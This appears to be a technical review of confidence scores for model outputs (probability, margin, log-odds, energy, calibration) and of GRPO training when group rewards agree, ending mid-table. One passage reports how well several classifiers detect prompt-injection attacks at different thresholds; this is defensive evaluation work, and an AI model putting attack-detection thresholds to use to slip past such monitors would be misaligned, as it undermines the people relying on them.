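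The scale also matters when a monitor averages several runs. Suppose two runs give one case probabilities of 0.999 and 0.70, and give another case 0.90 both times. The second case looks safer by average probability (0.85 versus 0.90), but the first looks safer by average log-odds (3.9 versus 2.2). Averaging probabilities makes sense if the system will act on one run chosen at random, while averaging log-odds makes more sense if the runs are noisy measurements of the same evidence.

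### Calibration and thresholds

Calibration concerns whether the numbers are right, whatever their order. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ answers into bins by top probability and compares each bin's average probability with the share of its answers that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average probability}_b\big|$$

If a bin holds 100 answers with an average probability of 0.97 and 90 of them are right, its gap is 0.07.

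Temperature scaling reduces this error by dividing every logit by one number $T$, chosen on labelled examples. On a yes-or-no question, it changes log-odds of $z$ to $z/T$. With $T = 2$, the log-odds for the full triage note would fall from 4.5 to 2.25, and the probability from 0.989 to 0.905. Platt scaling also adds a constant, changing $z$ to $az + b$. Both methods fit a straight line in log-odds, which would be a curve in probability. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function using only the order of the scores, so the fit is the same whether the scores are log-odds or probabilities.

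Delaunay found that such corrections often work well. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error of Tev1-0.8B from 0.189 to 0.037 on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. But it raised the error from 0.093 to 0.144 on probabilities that Qwen3.5-4B had written out as text, because the model used only a few distinct values. Platt scaling lowered the error on those same probabilities to 0.007. On a yes-or-no question, neither method changes the ranking as long as $a$ is positive.

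A good ranking can still lead to poor decisions if the threshold is badly set. Delaunay tested models on 150 harmless queries and 150 prompt-injection attacks, which are texts written to extract secrets or override a system's instructions. The table compares the default threshold of 0.5 with one set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless queries.

| Model | Attacks caught at 0.5 | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
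|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | 11% | 23% | 0.909 |
| Nimble-9B | 73% | 79% | 0.990 |
| Tev1-4B | 73% | 96% | 0.997 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, one-token answers | 52% | 95% | 0.984 |
| Gemma4-8B, one-token answers | 67% | 97% | 0.996 |
| Clef-27B | 96% | 99% | 0.998 |

At a threshold of 0.5, every model in the table except Tev1-0.8B raised no false alarms, so the threshold could have been lower. Switching to log-odds would not have caught more attacks, because a probability of 0.5 is log-odds of 0 and the same attacks fall below it. Temperature scaling would not have helped either, since 0 divided by any $T$ is still 0. Platt scaling could have, because its constant $b$ shifts the point where the probability crosses 0.5. However, with only 150 harmless queries, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate depends on one or two borderline cases, so the gains could be smaller in practice.

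The label on a score can mislead too. The "confidence" field in Ollama is a rescaled top probability, and with $K$ possible answers its formula is

$$\frac{p_{\text{top}} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

An earlier version of the program calculated the confidence field with a formula based on entropy. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the old formula gives 0.632 and the new one 0.844, so a software update could push an answer past a threshold of 0.8 without any change in the model. The field can also misrank cases when a developer merges answers afterwards. Suppose a model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.40 and "neutral" and "contradiction" 0.30 each. Merging the last two into "not entailment" gives that answer a probability of 0.60, but the confidence field is still 0.10. Delaunay merged answers this way on HANS, and for all seven decision models the merged probability was better than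 the confidence field at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

### Three or more answers

*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) gives an example of two images that the top probability and the margin rank in opposite orders. The logit-based scores below follow from the probabilities.

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.55, 0.23, 0.22 |
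| Log-odds of the top answer | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Difference between the top two probabilities | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Margin (difference between the top two logits) | 0.43 | 0.87 |

Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 60% on one image and 55% on another. The first image has the higher top probability and log-odds, but a stronger runner-up. If the probabilities were exactly right, the top probability would be the best possible score, because it would equal the chance that the answer is correct. The first answer would be wrong 40% of the time and the second 45%, whatever their margins. The margin can therefore do better only when the probabilities are inaccurate, for example when a model wrongly spreads probability over many implausible answers.

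Temperature scaling can also change how inputs rank by top probability when there are three or more answers. With $T = 0.5$, the top probabilities of the two images become 0.70 and 0.75, so the second now ranks higher. Ranking by top probability becomes the same as ranking by margin as $T$ approaches 0, and the same as ranking by the average gap between the top logit and the others as $T$ grows very large. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes this average gap as a score for spotting unfamiliar inputs. The usual top probability, with $T = 1$, lies between these extremes, so choosing among the three scores is partly a matter of choosing a temperature.

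Researchers compare the scores using selective prediction, in which a system accepts its most confident answers and defers the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of answers it accepts, and selective accuracy is the share of accepted answers that are right. If a model is right on a fraction $p$ of cases and accepts a fraction $c$, its selective accuracy is at most $p/c$, whatever confidence score is used. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, found that eight small language models named the right disease first for at most 4.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases. Even with a perfect confidence score, at most 46% of the most confident tenth of their answers would be right.

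When a model is accurate enough, how it ranks cases by confidence matters. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measures the error in a ranking by how many accepted and deferred cases would have to change places to make it perfect. Kuboyama compared the top probability, entropy and the margin between the top two probabilities on small photographs, using the share of photographs that were both accepted and misclassified, averaged over all levels of coverage. Each score was the best for at least one classifier, so none is a safe default, although their results may have differed very little.

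### Maximum-logit and energy scores

In 2019 and 2020, researchers proposed scores that keep the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. The maximum-logit score is simply the largest logit. The energy score combines all of them, and at a temperature of 1 it is

$$E = -\log\sum_k e^{o_k}$$

Lower energy counts as more confident. Both scores were meant to detect inputs unlike the training data, for which all the logits may be low, rather than wrong answers. Logits of 10, 9.9 and 0 give an energy of −10.6, while logits of 5, 0 and 0 give −5.0. The first case has the lower energy and so counts as more confident, although its top probability is 0.52 and the second's is 0.99.

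Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested how well these scores detect errors on 77 altered or unusually hard versions of the ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average AUROC for three classifiers.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Maximum logit | 0.802 | 0.808 | 0.785 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |

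The top probability performed best in every comparison. Shin and Kim did not test the margin. Their method, which combines the top probability with information from the activations, improved these averages by less than 0.01.

Energy is still used for its original purpose. *TriScore* (2026) computes it after subtracting each class's average logit, so that a class with usually high logits doesn't make every input look familiar. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) ranks scientific hypotheses using a language model's raw logits, and notes that two hypotheses with the same probability can get different scores. That difference might be informative, but it might also come from the offset that softmax training leaves undetermined.

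### When stated confidence collapses

A model asked to rate its own confidence can give almost the same rating every time. Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues (2026), in *TASR*, built a system that answers questions from retrieved paragraphs, adding one paragraph per round for up to five rounds. In each round, the model gave a short answer and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It chose 5 in 96.5% of cases. The margin at the first token of the answer ranged from about 0 to 14.9, and averaged 6.71 for right answers and 3.96 for wrong ones.

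After calibration, the margin had a Brier score of 0.199, compared with 0.235 for stated confidence and 0.246 for a baseline with no information about individual answers (lower is better). Kieback and colleagues say that the margin separates right from wrong answers 40 times better than stated confidence does. They got that figure by dividing the gap between right and wrong answers in the margin (2.75) by the gap in stated confidence (0.07). The two gaps are on different scales, so the Brier scores are a fairer comparison.

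The collapse depends partly on the prompt. When the model had to state its confidence before answering, the ratings spread out, and calibrated stated confidence gave the best rule for when to stop retrieving. But the answers got worse, with F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, falling from 69.4 to 63.8 after five rounds.

These results favour reading a model's logits over asking it for an assessment. They don't show that the margin beats the top probability, because Kieback and colleagues did not test the top probability. It would probably have ranked most answers much as the margin did.

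A better confidence score also did little for the finished system, which stops once the model repeats its previous answer and the calibrated margin implies more than a 25% chance of being right. In a pilot, measuring the margin over the whole answer instead of its first token raised its correlation with correctness from 0.38 to as much as 0.60. F1 still changed by at most 0.22 points, because the repetition check usually determined when the system stopped. A lower Brier score didn't guarantee a better stopping rule either. Using a separate calibration curve for each round gave a slightly worse Brier score than using one curve for all rounds (0.195 against 0.192), but a higher F1 (59.0 against 57.9). The Brier score averages over all answers, while a stopping rule depends on the answers near its threshold.

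### An offset shared by every candidate

The clearest case for the margin comes from systems that rank candidates by raw scores. Jiang and colleagues write the score of candidate $d$ for case $x$ as

$$s(d \mid x) = b(x) + r(d \mid x)$$

where $b(x)$ is an offset shared by every candidate and $r(d \mid x)$ is specific to one. A patient with a long list of symptoms may, for example, get high scores for every disease. The top score includes this offset, but subtracting the second-highest score removes it.

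Jiang and colleagues tested the margin on Exomiser, a tool that ranks genes as possible causes of a patient's disease, using only the symptoms of 939 patients with ultra-rare diseases. Exomiser ranked the right gene first for 13.3% of them. Among the tenth of patients with the largest margins, it was right for 29.0% (95% interval, 17.7% to 42.7%). The top score could not be used to choose a tenth because too many patients were tied. On a second system, which they built themselves, accuracy was 45.8% when they selected patients by the top score and 81.0% when they selected by the margin. Subtracting an estimate of the offset from the top score raised its accuracy to 80.3%, though only after they also adjusted a temperature. This supports the explanation that the offset had caused the top score's lower accuracy.

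When Jiang and colleagues linked medical terms to database entries using scores already on a fixed scale, the margin had no clear advantage. With unnormalized scores from a keyword search on the same terms, using the margin raised the AUROC from 0.743 to 0.793. The study therefore shows that a margin can beat a raw score, but not that it beats the top probability, because a softmax over the candidates also removes any offset their scores share.

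Removing the offset can also discard useful information. In a test that matched scientific claims to abstracts, the margin predicted whether the first abstract was relevant better than the top score did (0.836 against 0.764). The researchers then hid some of the relevant abstracts and tested how well each score predicted whether the collection still contained one. The margin was the worst of the three scores they tried on this task, because it doesn't reflect whether all the scores are low, which would suggest that no abstract is relevant.

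The system's margin also depended on how many symptoms doctors had recorded. None of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded symptoms had a margin large enough to enter the most confident tenth, while about a quarter of patients with more than fifteen did. Yet the system was right for 19.4% of these 217 patients, not much below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven symptoms.

### Large margins on wrong answers

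In the retrieval study, Gemma-4-31B had an average margin of 9.5 on open-domain questions, about twice that of the other two models, but its answers were the least accurate. Calibrating each model separately reversed the order and gave Gemma the lowest estimated chance of being right. Raw margins from different models therefore shouldn't be judged against the same threshold.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, found confident errors in a different task. They asked language models whether past conversations supported the short notes that AI agents had stored about them, and scored each note by the log-odds of "yes" against "no". When Qwen3-30B-A3B accepted every note with log-odds above zero, it accepted 96% to 99% of the unsupported ones. Only two of 400 notes had log-odds between −1 and 1, so almost none of these errors were near the threshold.

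The log-odds could also change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. When Liu and Zhao asked the models to check four additional true details, the median log-odds for supported notes fell by 7.7 for Qwen and by 20.0 for Llama-3.3-70B. Qwen still accepted 98% of these notes, but Llama's acceptance rate fell from 97% to 36%.

Identical requests gave different results on Qwen, which uses only part of its network for each token. The median difference in log-odds between two runs was about 0.2 to 0.5, compared with about 0.00000001 on the other two models, which use the whole network for every token. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.62 but a probability of 0.989 only to 0.993. Log-odds therefore preserve differences among confident answers that a rounded probability would lose, but on a model like Qwen the smallest of these differences may be noise.

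Cenacchi and colleagues looked for another weakness, confident predictions that collapse when some of the input is missing or noisy. Neither the margin (AUROC 0.434) nor energy (0.510) was useful for finding them. A score that measures the effect of removing groups of features reached 0.915. These predictions aren't necessarily wrong, but they show that a score from a single run can miss how narrowly a prediction is supported. Probes that read activations are another way to look for errors that the margin misses.

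### Choosing a score with labelled cases

Nobody can tell from unlabelled scores alone whether to use the margin or the top score. Jiang and colleagues prove this with two imaginary worlds where the scores look the same, the top score and the margin vary independently, and half of the answers are right. In the first world, the right answers are those with above-average margins, and in the second, they are those with above-average top scores. Accepting the half of the answers with the largest margins therefore gives 100% accuracy in the first world and 50% in the second.

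Choosing a score therefore requires labelled cases, sometimes many. In Kuboyama's tests, finding the best of three scores over all levels of coverage required labelling 68% to 91% of 10,000 photographs. Finding one within 0.0005 of the best still required labelling 50% to 67%.

An organization that has already fixed its coverage can compare the two scores with fewer labels. Suppose a hospital will accept 8,000 of 10,000 answers, and the margin and the top probability both accept 7,700 of the same answers. Each score then accepts 300 answers that the other defers. The hospital needs to label only those 600, because the 7,700 shared answers add the same number of errors to both totals.

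For a fair comparison, the hospital should compute both scores from full-precision logits and try several temperatures for the top probability, which may match or beat the margin at one of them. It should choose the temperature using separate cases and repeat the runs if the model's outputs vary. The comparison would show which score is better, but guaranteeing a level of accuracy takes far more data. Jiang and colleagues estimate that certifying 80% accuracy at 10% coverage would require about 26,600 patients with ultra-rare diseases.

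## Whether reinforcement learning loses its signal when outcomes agree

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, compares sampled responses to the same prompt, so it gets no signal from a group whose responses all receive the same reward. In one training run on mathematics problems, such groups occurred in more than half of the steps. The main drawback is wasted computation, because groups with mixed results still provide most of the information about right and wrong answers. A nearly deterministic policy is a different problem because its average gradient is small, and sampling more responses doesn't increase it.

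### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

A policy gradient method changes a model's weights $\theta$ so that its average reward rises. If the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the response earns reward $R$, then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction to move the weights to make the response $y$ more likely. Each sampled response moves the weights in its direction if its reward is above the baseline $b$, and in the opposite direction if its reward is below. The choice of $b$ doesn't affect the average update, because probabilities sum to 1 and the directions therefore average to zero, but a good baseline makes the updates less noisy.

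GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward $\mu$ as the baseline. It then divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of their rewards to get each response's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose six of eight responses are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then $\mu$ is 0.75 and $\sigma$ is 0.43, so the advantage is 0.58 for each right response and −1.73 for each wrong one. If all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and $\sigma$ is zero. The formula then gives 0/0, and standard implementations set the advantage to zero instead.

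Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the resulting update. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are right, it equals

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions of the right and wrong responses. With eight responses, $\sigma$ is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for seven right answers and 0 for eight. A single wrong answer is thus enough to give the group two-thirds of the maximum weight.

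### How often every response agrees

If a policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, and the samples are independent, the chance of a zero-variance group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

The formula is symmetric, so a success rate of 0.05 gives the same chance of a mixed group as 0.95. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a small model that answered only 0.08% of school mathematics questions correctly. At that rate, all the answers would be wrong in 99.4% of groups of eight. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, which would make about 80% of groups mixed.

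Calculations from an average success rate underestimate how often all the outcomes in a group agree, because real datasets combine very easy and very hard problems. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the separate success rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and calculated that outcomes would all agree in 44% of groups of eight. If the model solved every problem half the time, the figure would be under 1%.

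The problem can be worse in actual training runs. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 16,882 steps of GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, with eight responses per prompt, and found zero-variance groups in 58.77% of the steps. The rate rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late in training.

They counted all-right and all-wrong groups together, so the rise doesn't show that the model was mastering its prompts. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does report a growing share of all-right groups. In the runs analysed in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), by contrast, hard prompts were the most likely to give no signal. Prompts with the published label "unlearnable" gave none 68.2% of the time, compared with 53.2% for "learnable" prompts and 21.3% for easy ones.

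### What an all-correct group could still teach

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SCOPE-RL* that training loses information when it treats all correct responses alike, because a right-or-wrong reward can't distinguish a well-organized solution from one that repeats itself or contains an error that doesn't affect the answer. Yu and colleagues found such errors in responses to 500 MATH problems. A language model judged each step without being told whether the final answer was right, and marked 6.6% of the steps in correct solutions as wrong.

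Correct solutions therefore differ in quality, but right-or-wrong rewards miss these differences whether or not the outcomes in a group agree. GRPO reinforces a correct solution's faulty steps along with its good ones when the group is mixed, but not when every solution in the group is correct.

The opposing view is that a model has little left to learn from a problem it already solves. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested 190 MATH problems on which 512 responses from a small model had been either all right or all wrong. During training on these problems, the advantages vanished and the updates came mainly from the KL penalty, a term that pulls the policy back toward a reference model. The study concludes that such prompts mainly keep the policy from drifting.

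This result follows almost directly from the formula, since only the KL penalty remains when every advantage is zero. It shows what GRPO does with these prompts, but not whether the responses contained anything useful. The result also depends on the training recipe, since DAPO has no KL penalty and an all-correct group there would have no effect.

Another experiment in the same study suggests that a model can still learn from problems it solved eight times out of eight before training. Training on these problems produced small, steady gains, presumably because later samples included some failures. Combining them with problems of medium difficulty worked better than training on the full dataset.

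A calculation narrows the dispute. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group mean has the same effect as subtracting the mean of the other responses, apart from a factor of $(G-1)/G$. Subtracting the mean of the others leaves the average gradient correct. So if GRPO didn't divide by $\sigma$, the average update from a prompt would be

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla_\theta\,p$$

The average gradient across groups counts every zero-variance group as zero. With eight responses per group, this average is seven-eighths of the true gradient at any success rate, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. For a prompt with a 95% success rate, all of the signal comes from the one-third of groups that contain a failure. The other two-thirds waste computation and make training noisier, but they don't bias it.

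Dividing by $\sigma$ makes the loss of signal look larger because it gives extra weight to prompts with success rates near 0 or 1, and small groups deliver only part of that weight. At a success rate of 0.95, a group of eight gives on average 54% of the update that a very large group would give. A group needs 69 responses to reach 95% of that update, compared with 11 at a success rate of 0.5.

If only correctness matters, groups of answers that are all correct add little to training. The argument that signal is lost depends on differences between the answers that the reward doesn't record, such as the quality of the reasoning.

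### Skipping prompts that give no signal

DAPO uses dynamic sampling, which discards every zero-variance group and keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full. A 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50 when dynamic sampling was added to DAPO's other changes.

At the rate Yu and colleagues measured, filling a batch would require sampling about 2.4 times as many groups. *DAPO* argues that this needn't slow training much, because the longest responses usually determine how long generation takes. But the benefit may disappear when methods get equal amounts of data. Under that condition, *COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that DAPO's average accuracy equalled GRPO's on a 3-billion-parameter model and was 1.4 percentage points lower on a 7-billion-parameter one.

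*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling held accuracy back after about step 75. It attributes this to the filter, which can remove the correct responses and leave only inferior ones to compare. That doesn't match DAPO's rule, which removes whole groups of responses, so the cause remains unclear.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that discarding groups whose outcomes all agree biases training toward problems of medium difficulty. But plain GRPO has the same bias, because it gives those groups zero weight. Reinforce-Ada instead varies the number of responses per prompt, so that hard prompts get more chances to succeed. *LEEPS* (2026) avoids the extra generation by trying to predict which prompts will give mixed results before sampling any responses.

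### Scoring the reasoning

SCOPE-RL adds information that the right-or-wrong reward lacks. Its training has two stages. For problems that the model usually fails, it poses a chain of sub-questions and gives partial credit for answering them in order. It then returns to the original problems and rewards correct solutions according to their quality:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the answer is wrong}\\ S_u\,\Phi\,\kappa & \text{if the answer is right}\end{cases}$$

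A separate language model labels each step of a correct solution. $S_u$ is the share of useful steps, $\Phi$ lowers the reward for mechanical, redundant, reversed or wrong steps, and $\kappa$ falls slowly as the number of steps grows. Two correct solutions can now earn different rewards, so a group in which every solution is correct can still update the model.

Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two sets of problems and tested it on mathematics and science questions.

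| Training set and method | Average accuracy | Useful steps | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math, GRPO | 55.8% | 56.8% | 6,936 |
| DAPO-Math, sub-questions only | 65.9% | 60.7% | 6,948 |
| DAPO-Math, both stages | 66.4% | 64.5% | 5,815 |
| Big-Math, GRPO | 53.6% | 59.7% | 8,228 |
| Big-Math, sub-questions only | 62.4% | 61.9% | 6,245 |
| Big-Math, both stages | 64.8% | 66.5% | 5,994 |

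Most of the gain in accuracy came from the sub-questions, which help with problems the model fails. Scoring the quality of correct solutions added only 0.5 and 2.4 percentage points, although it raised the share of useful steps and shortened the responses. This suggests that all-correct groups contain more information about efficiency than about how to solve more problems. That conclusion is uncertain, because the quality reward also changes the updates from mixed groups.

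The method requires a language model to read every correct response. GRPO's normalization can also magnify that model's scoring mistakes. If half of an all-correct group scores 0.51 and the other half 0.50, dividing by $\sigma$ gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

Rewarding tidy solutions may also reduce variety. On one set of 15 AIME problems, the model solved 14 within 128 attempts after the sub-question stage but only 12 after the quality stage. Rewards based on the probability of a known answer would not need a judge, but the designer would have to choose which function of the probability to use.

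### Comparing across the batch

COPO compares prompts with one another. It calculates the mean reward for each prompt, subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. Every response to a prompt gets the same advantage, which is positive if the prompt's mean reward is above the batch mean. COPO blends this advantage with the usual GRPO advantage and gives the batch comparison more weight when the sampled answers agree.

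The method needs no judge and no extra samples. On MATH-500, a test set of 500 competition problems, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 55.8% to 60.4%, but on AIME 2024 it fell from 7.1% to 6.7%. The 7-billion-parameter model improved by 2.2 percentage points on MATH-500 and 1.0 on AIME 2024.

Two variants of the method, tested on the 3-billion-parameter model, help show where the 4.6-point gain on MATH-500 comes from. Using the batch comparison only for all-wrong groups gained 3.1 points. Using it for every group, without comparing responses to the same prompt, was nearly as accurate as the full method. The improvement therefore can't come only from recovering a signal from all-correct groups.

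On average, the batch comparison also adds little information. A response's reward minus a fixed baseline $b$ splits into two parts:

$$R_i - b = (R_i-\mu) + (\mu-b)$$

GRPO without its division uses the first part, which contributes $(G-1)/G$ of the average gradient. COPO adds the second part, which contributes the remaining $1/G$. For a prompt that the model always solves, the second part averages to zero, so it only reinforces whichever correct responses the model happened to sample. Han and colleagues acknowledge that giving every response the same advantage makes credit assignment less precise.

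Results from other methods also suggest that groups of failures are the more valuable ones to recover. In *Distill Where You Fail*, Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate a stronger one on 57,000 mathematics problems. Training worked better with only the 9,000 problems that the small model had failed eight times than with all 57,000. It worked best with the 2,000 of those 9,000 that the stronger model always solved.

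They also tested RL-ZVP, which builds advantages for zero-variance groups from the policy's own token entropy. It averaged lower than plain GRPO on mathematics for all three student models. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), RL-ZVP and another method without a teacher scored close to GRPO.

EP-GRPO is a possible exception. It uses changes in token probabilities relative to a reference model as an extra signal and raised average accuracy from 18.1% to 22.9% on a 3-billion-parameter model. But it also reweights tokens in mixed groups, so the gain may not come from zero-variance groups. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the model's activations to supply the missing signal, ranking wrong responses by how closely their activations resemble those of earlier correct ones.

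### When the policy is nearly deterministic

Zero-variance groups become common when a policy's outputs lose their variety. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter coding model on worked solutions for different lengths of time before starting GRPO. Longer fine-tuning raised the model's single-attempt success rate from 15.1% to 18.7% but nearly halved the entropy of its first output token. During GRPO, the model with the least fine-tuning reached an 80.6% chance of solving a problem within ten attempts, while the model with the most reached 48.1%.

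In one run, the most heavily fine-tuned model's success rate fell to 2%. At success rates below 8.3%, more than half of all groups of eight are entirely wrong. A larger model that started at 35% or higher didn't collapse. Longer fine-tuning changes more than entropy, so the experiment doesn't prove that low entropy caused the failure.

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse a problem that remains even with unlimited samples. They want a model to fall back on abstaining or another safe action when it is unlikely to succeed. The natural reward is 1 for success, $c$ for falling back and 0 for an error, with $c$ between 0 and 1. If the probabilities of success, falling back and error are $p_S$, $p_F$ and $p_E$, the average reward is $J = p_S + c\,p_F$.

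Their proof that the gradient of $J$ vanishes takes four steps:

1. The gradient of each outcome's probability is $p_o\,g_o$, where $g_o$ is the average direction of the responses with that outcome.
2. The three probabilities sum to 1, so $p_S g_S + p_F g_F + p_E g_E = 0$.
3. If the gradients of the logits are bounded and responses have a maximum length, no $g_o$ is longer than some constant $M$.
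4. Using step 2 to eliminate $g_F$ gives

$$\nabla J = (1-c)\,p_S\,g_S - c\,p_E\,g_E, \qquad \|\nabla J\| \le M(p_S+p_E) = M(1-p_F)$$

As the probability of falling back, $p_F$, approaches 1, the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to $1-p_F$. The same is true for the other two outcomes as their probabilities approach 1. Drawing more samples makes the estimate of the gradient more accurate but doesn't make the gradient larger.

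The bound explains why a policy gets stuck, but not why it started falling back. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts and falling back earns 0.4. An attempt earns 0.2 on average, so early updates favour falling back, even though learning to solve the task could eventually earn 1. By the time the probability of falling back reaches 0.99, the model makes almost no attempts to learn from.

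Arora and colleagues saw this collapse in a maze where a small network could either reach a goal or retreat to a safe square. With $c = 0.4$, both GRPO and RLOO, a similar method that doesn't divide by $\sigma$, soon produced policies that always retreated. With RLOO, the same thing happened at every tested value of $c$ from 0.3 up, while $c = 0.1$ almost eliminated retreats. RLOO also produced a language model that abstained on every mathematics problem in training.

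Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximizes a log-barrier objective:

$$J_{\log} = (1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

GracefulRL's objective falls without limit as the probability of success approaches 0 or the probability of error approaches 1. The slope of $\log p_S$ is the slope of $p_S$ divided by $p_S$, which cancels the factor of $p_S$ that made the gradient vanish. Suppose $p_F$ is 0.99, $p_S$ and $p_E$ are both 0.005, and $c$ is 0.4. The weight on $g_S$ is then 0.003 under the ordinary objective and 0.6 under GracefulRL's. The logarithm helps because the probability of success is near 0, where log-probability changes quickly. When every response succeeds, GracefulRL's update is also zero, so it doesn't recover a signal from all-correct groups.

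The proof covers only average gradients, and it assumes that $g_S$ doesn't shrink to zero. In practice, the training algorithm still makes no update when all eight sampled responses fall back. With $p_S$ at 0.005, only about 4% of groups would include a success, although GracefulRL gives a rare success much more weight. Sampling more responses per prompt improved the results in the maze.

In the main test, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned five levels of caution, each set by an instruction in the prompt. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and the success rate by 3.1 percentage points. The model used its fallback on another 73.3% of attempts, with a net loss of about one right answer for every 23 errors avoided. The less cautious setting told the model to answer even when unsure, which may have raised its error rate and made the improvement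 look larger. Arora and colleagues haven't tested the method on coding agents or other long tasks.

### A test of how much signal is lost

Researchers could study what a model could still learn from all-correct groups by taking one partly trained model and collecting the prompts on which all eight of its responses were correct. Sampling several hundred more responses to each prompt would separate the prompts the model sometimes fails from those it solves almost every time.

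They could then train four copies of the model with the same total computation, including any used to judge responses. For the first, they would discard the all-correct groups and use the freed computation for other prompts. For the second, they would draw more responses to the same prompts. For the third, they would score the reasoning, but only within all-correct groups. For the fourth, they would shuffle those scores among the responses before using them, because any nonzero advantage changes the policy and might help by chance.

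The researchers should measure accuracy on new problems, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts, and response length. If real scores improved accuracy more than both shuffled scores and extra work on other prompts, GRPO would be losing information that helps a model solve problems. If real scores only shortened responses, the lost information would mainly affect efficiency. Groups whose answers are all wrong need a separate test, in which sub-questions or a stronger model supply the missing signal.

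## Which function of a probability should serve as the reward

Some training methods build the reward from a probability, such as the probability a model gives to a known correct answer or a judge's probability that a response is good. The designer can use the probability $p$ itself, its logarithm, its log-odds, or a verdict of 1 or 0. Log-probability has the best record so far, mainly because it still responds to changes when $p$ is tiny. Near certainty it is as flat as $p$, unlike log-odds, which can reward a model for overstating its confidence. A flat reward can also be useful when the probability comes from an imperfect judge.

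### Four rewards from one probability

| Reward | $p = 0.001$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.99$ | $p = 0.9999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict (1 if $p$ is above 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $p$ | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| $\log p$ | −6.91 | −0.69 | −0.0101 | −0.0001 |
| Log-odds | −6.91 | 0 | 4.60 | 9.21 |

Suppose better reasoning adds 1 to the log-odds of the right answer. Starting from $p = 0.001$, this raises $p$ by only 0.0017 but $\log p$ by 1.00. Starting from $p = 0.99$, it raises both by 0.0063. The expansion of the logarithm explains why they agree there:

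$$\log p = -(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2 - \dots \approx p - 1$$

When $p$ is near 0, however, $\log p$ is almost equal to the log-odds, because $1-p$ is almost 1. So $\log p$ behaves like log-odds for answers the model is likely to get wrong, and like $p$ for answers it is likely to get right.

Log-odds give the strongest signal near 1. But raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.99 adds about 4.6 to the reward, and so does raising it from 0.99 to 0.9999, although the first increase prevents about 50 times as many errors.

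### What standardization changes

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so only the order and relative spacing of the rewards matter. The table shows the resulting advantages for a group of four responses with probabilities close to 1.

| Reward | $p = 0.99$ | $p = 0.995$ | $p = 0.999$ | $p = 0.9999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
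| $p$ | −1.53 | −0.25 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| $\log p$ | −1.53 | −0.25 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
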